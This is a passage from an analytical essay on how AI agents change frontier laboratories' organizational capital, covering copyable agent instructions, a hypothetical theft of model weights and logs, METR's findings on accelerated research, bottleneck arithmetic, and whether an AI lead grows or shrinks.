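2. To hand work to agents, a laboratory must therefore write down what its staff used to keep in their heads.
3. What nobody writes down can still reach the model, if the laboratory trains it on records of internal work.
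4. Anyone who gets hold of the text and the weights can copy them exactly.

It would follow that organizational capital gradually turns into something more like a secret: large, but portable.

A simulation in Ghosh's *Frontier Autolab* (2026) is an extreme case of the first two premises. AI agents played a technology company with sixteen roles, from chief executive to internal critic, through nine periods between 1990 and 2040. In one run, a new agent wrote each memo and made each board decision, starting only from a folder of shared files. A thief who copied that folder and used the same model would have had the entire company.

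Real laboratories are far from this, but they are moving towards it. A researcher's spoken correction to a colleague leaves no record, but she types her corrections to an agent, and the laboratory can keep them. If people step in on half of the longer tasks, a laboratory with thousands of agents collects many such corrections, each containing a little of a researcher's judgment. Laboratories could train the next model on them, although outsiders don't know how much they do this. The corrections will often show what the researcher wanted changed but not why.

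Anthropic has acted as if a document could reveal some of what makes it fast. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If a few pages could make rivals faster, part of Anthropic's advantage can be written down briefly and copied. But McCandlish also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason, and a company about to sell shares to the public has an interest in seeming to have valuable secrets.

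The second premise is the weakest. Written instructions for agents are still nominal routines in Winter's sense, even if agents follow them more literally than bakers follow a recipe card. The instructions may also work only with the model they were written for, since engineers adjust the wording until that model does what they want. If so, the instructions, the weights and the internal tools depend on one another, and a thief who gets one without the others may gain little. The argument is therefore much stronger for a spy who copies everything than for an engineer who leaves with what she remembers.

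### Why a lead may become harder to match

The opposite argument starts from the same agents:

1. A better model makes its owner's research faster.
2. Laboratories use their best models internally for months before they sell them, if they sell them at all.
3. The faster research produces the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research again.
4. To get the full benefit, staff must learn to work with agents and the laboratory must reorganize around them, which takes time.

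A laboratory that is ahead would then move further ahead, and money alone wouldn't let a rival catch up.

METR's data support the second premise. Anthropic had not released the models behind its acceleration, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have denied that progress had sped up. Comparisons of public models may therefore miss part of the gap between laboratories.

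The fourth premise is an old one in economics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that firms gain little from general-purpose technologies such as computers and AI until they also invest in new procedures, training and ways of organizing work. Statistics count the cost of these investments but mostly miss the assets that result, so measured productivity growth is too low at first and too high later, when the assets raise output. Counting the intangible assets that go with computer hardware and software raised the estimated level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

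Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 people assigns 200 of them for a year to build tools and procedures for agents. The other 800 produce all of its research that year, so an outsider who doesn't count the tools sees productivity fall by 20 per cent. The next year all 1,000 do research, and the tools make each of them 1.5 times as productive. The outsider sees output rise from 800 to 1,500, or 88 per cent, although staff became only 50 per cent more productive. Part of the doubling that METR measured could likewise be a delayed return on Anthropic's earlier work. A laboratory that buys the same model today would still have to build its own tools and procedures, and its measured output would fall while it did.

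In Anthropic's account of the reorganization, once Claude was writing most of the code, people couldn't review it fast enough, and staff had far more new ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Anthropic thinks the ability to find and fix such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organization can have. This skill would be organizational capital in the ordinary sense, since no file contains it and a company improves at it by practice.

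Bottlenecks also limit the first premise. If coding takes up a share f of the work and agents make it s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

When coding is half of the work and agents make it eight times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used similar reasoning to interpret Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, engineers could use at most twice as much code as before, so an eightfold rise means either that much of the new code contributes little or that easily produced code partly replaces other work. For example, a team might test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. This is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

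Working with agents may also wear away some of a team's know-how. One Anthropic employee described small favours between colleagues, such as help with a script, as a gift economy that created mutual awareness. Claude is faster, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". The relational contracts that GM found so hard to build depend on such exchanges. Another employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are only two comments from a large company, but if they are typical, teams are losing know-how faster than their laboratory's output shows, and the laboratory would notice only when the agents failed.

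### A theft without the staff

Suppose a competent rival laboratory with plenty of chips is four months behind the leader. It steals the weights of the leader's best internal model, the instructions the leader's agents work from, and the leader's experiment log, but hires none of the leader's people.

In the first week, the rival has to get the model running. It could serve a few dozen researchers with simple software, but serving thousands of agents cheaply is the kind of inference work that OpenAI's agents mostly fail at, so the rival's engineers would have to do much of it themselves. Once the model is running, the rival has as good a research assistant as the leader does. Its agents can read the whole experiment log in a day or so, which would take a person months, and list which of the rival's planned experiments the leader has already tried. The weights can also reveal some of the innovations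 that went into the model, such as its architecture, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

Over the first quarter, the rival tries to build on what it has. The instructions refer to tools, clusters and file names that exist only at the leader, so the rival's engineers have to rewrite them. When the rival repeats the experiments in the log, most probably give the same results, but some don't. A researcher at the leader could ask whoever ran the experiment, but the rival can ask only the stolen model, which may answer correctly if the leader trained it on internal discussions, or may make up a convincing answer. The agents still need people to correct them, and the rival's researchers know the leader's system only from its files.

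The rival also has to pay for the agents. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of them a day, at the prices outside customers pay. At $600 a day, 1,000 such researchers would cost $150 million over a year of 250 working days, and the heaviest users cost far more. A frontier laboratory can afford this, but a small company with the same stolen files could use only a fraction of them.

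By the end of the quarter, the rival may have trained the stolen model further and begun a larger one. The leader will have made progress too, and three months at the pace METR measured equal nearly six at the old rate.

When the technique changes, the log loses most of its value and the weights start to become outdated. The instructions that still help are those about how to work, such as what to test first and when to give up on an idea. Ghosh's simulation suggests how such instructions shape a company. After each period, an AI judge added lessons to a playbook that the company had to use in later periods. In three runs the lessons were mostly about technology, markets and buyers, and the company changed its business at all eight opportunities. In the fourth run the lessons were only about how to validate a product, and the company changed its business three times. A rival that adopted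 the leader's instructions might also adopt its habits, including bad ones.

The simulated companies were also better at noticing a change than at acting on it. In all 24 periods that Ghosh compared with real history, the judge rated the company's recognition of the coming technology above its choice of what to build. In 1996, for example, a research memo proposed ranking web pages by users' clicks, but the board chose an electronic ordering system close to its existing business. GM had similar trouble with Toyota's methods. But Ghosh ran only four simulations, the models already knew how history had turned out, and in each run the same model played the company and judged it. The results are therefore evidence about AI models more than about companies.

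At this stage the leader's advantage is mainly its people, who decide which new technique deserves the next large training run. This advantage lasts only as long as agents are bad at such decisions. If agents become good at them, the weights will contain that judgment too, and anyone who then steals the weights will get it.

### What happens to a lead when progress speeds up

The two arguments make different predictions about leads, and a simple calculation shows how they differ. Suppose that the leader is four months ahead when agents double its pace. The table gives the position a year later, and measures capability in months of progress at the old pace:

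| Who speeds up | Leader's gain since the start | Follower's position on the same scale | Gap in capability | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 24 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| The follower too, once it reaches the level at which the leader sped up | 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Both at once | 24 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The first row shows the strong form of the compounding argument, in which the follower never learns to use agents as well as the leader does. In the second row, every laboratory gets the same boost from its own models once those models are good enough. The follower repeats the leader's path four months later, so the lead stays at four months while the gap in capability doubles. In the third row, the know-how spreads quickly or the follower can buy equally good agents, and the lead halves.

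Anthropic and OpenAI both report large gains from agents, so the second or third row seems to fit them better than the first. METR studied only Anthropic, and it isn't clear whether trailing laboratories have sped up too.

Theft matters most in the first row. A follower that needs three months to absorb stolen files can use them to cut an eight-month lead to about three months, but it gains little if it is only two months behind. Faster progress therefore makes stolen files less useful to close rivals and more useful to those far behind.

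Much also depends on whether the feedback sustains itself. Suppose each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r is 0.5, an initial doubling of efficiency leads to another half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two doublings. If r is above 1, each round is larger than the last until something else runs short. The doubled pace that METR found is compatible with either case. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it had no confidence in that conclusion.

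If the feedback dies out, the leader's burst ends first, the follower has its own burst a few months later, and the gap in capability shrinks back to about its earlier size. If the feedback continues, the gap grows as long as the follower is behind, even when the follower knows everything the leader knew four months earlier. In that case, a short lead could matter a great deal while it lasts, whatever its source.

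Automation also changes what counts as know-how. A laboratory with twice as many chips can run twice as many agents. Once agents do most of the research, a laboratory may pull ahead because it has more computing power than its rivals, even if its extra progress seems to come from better organization.
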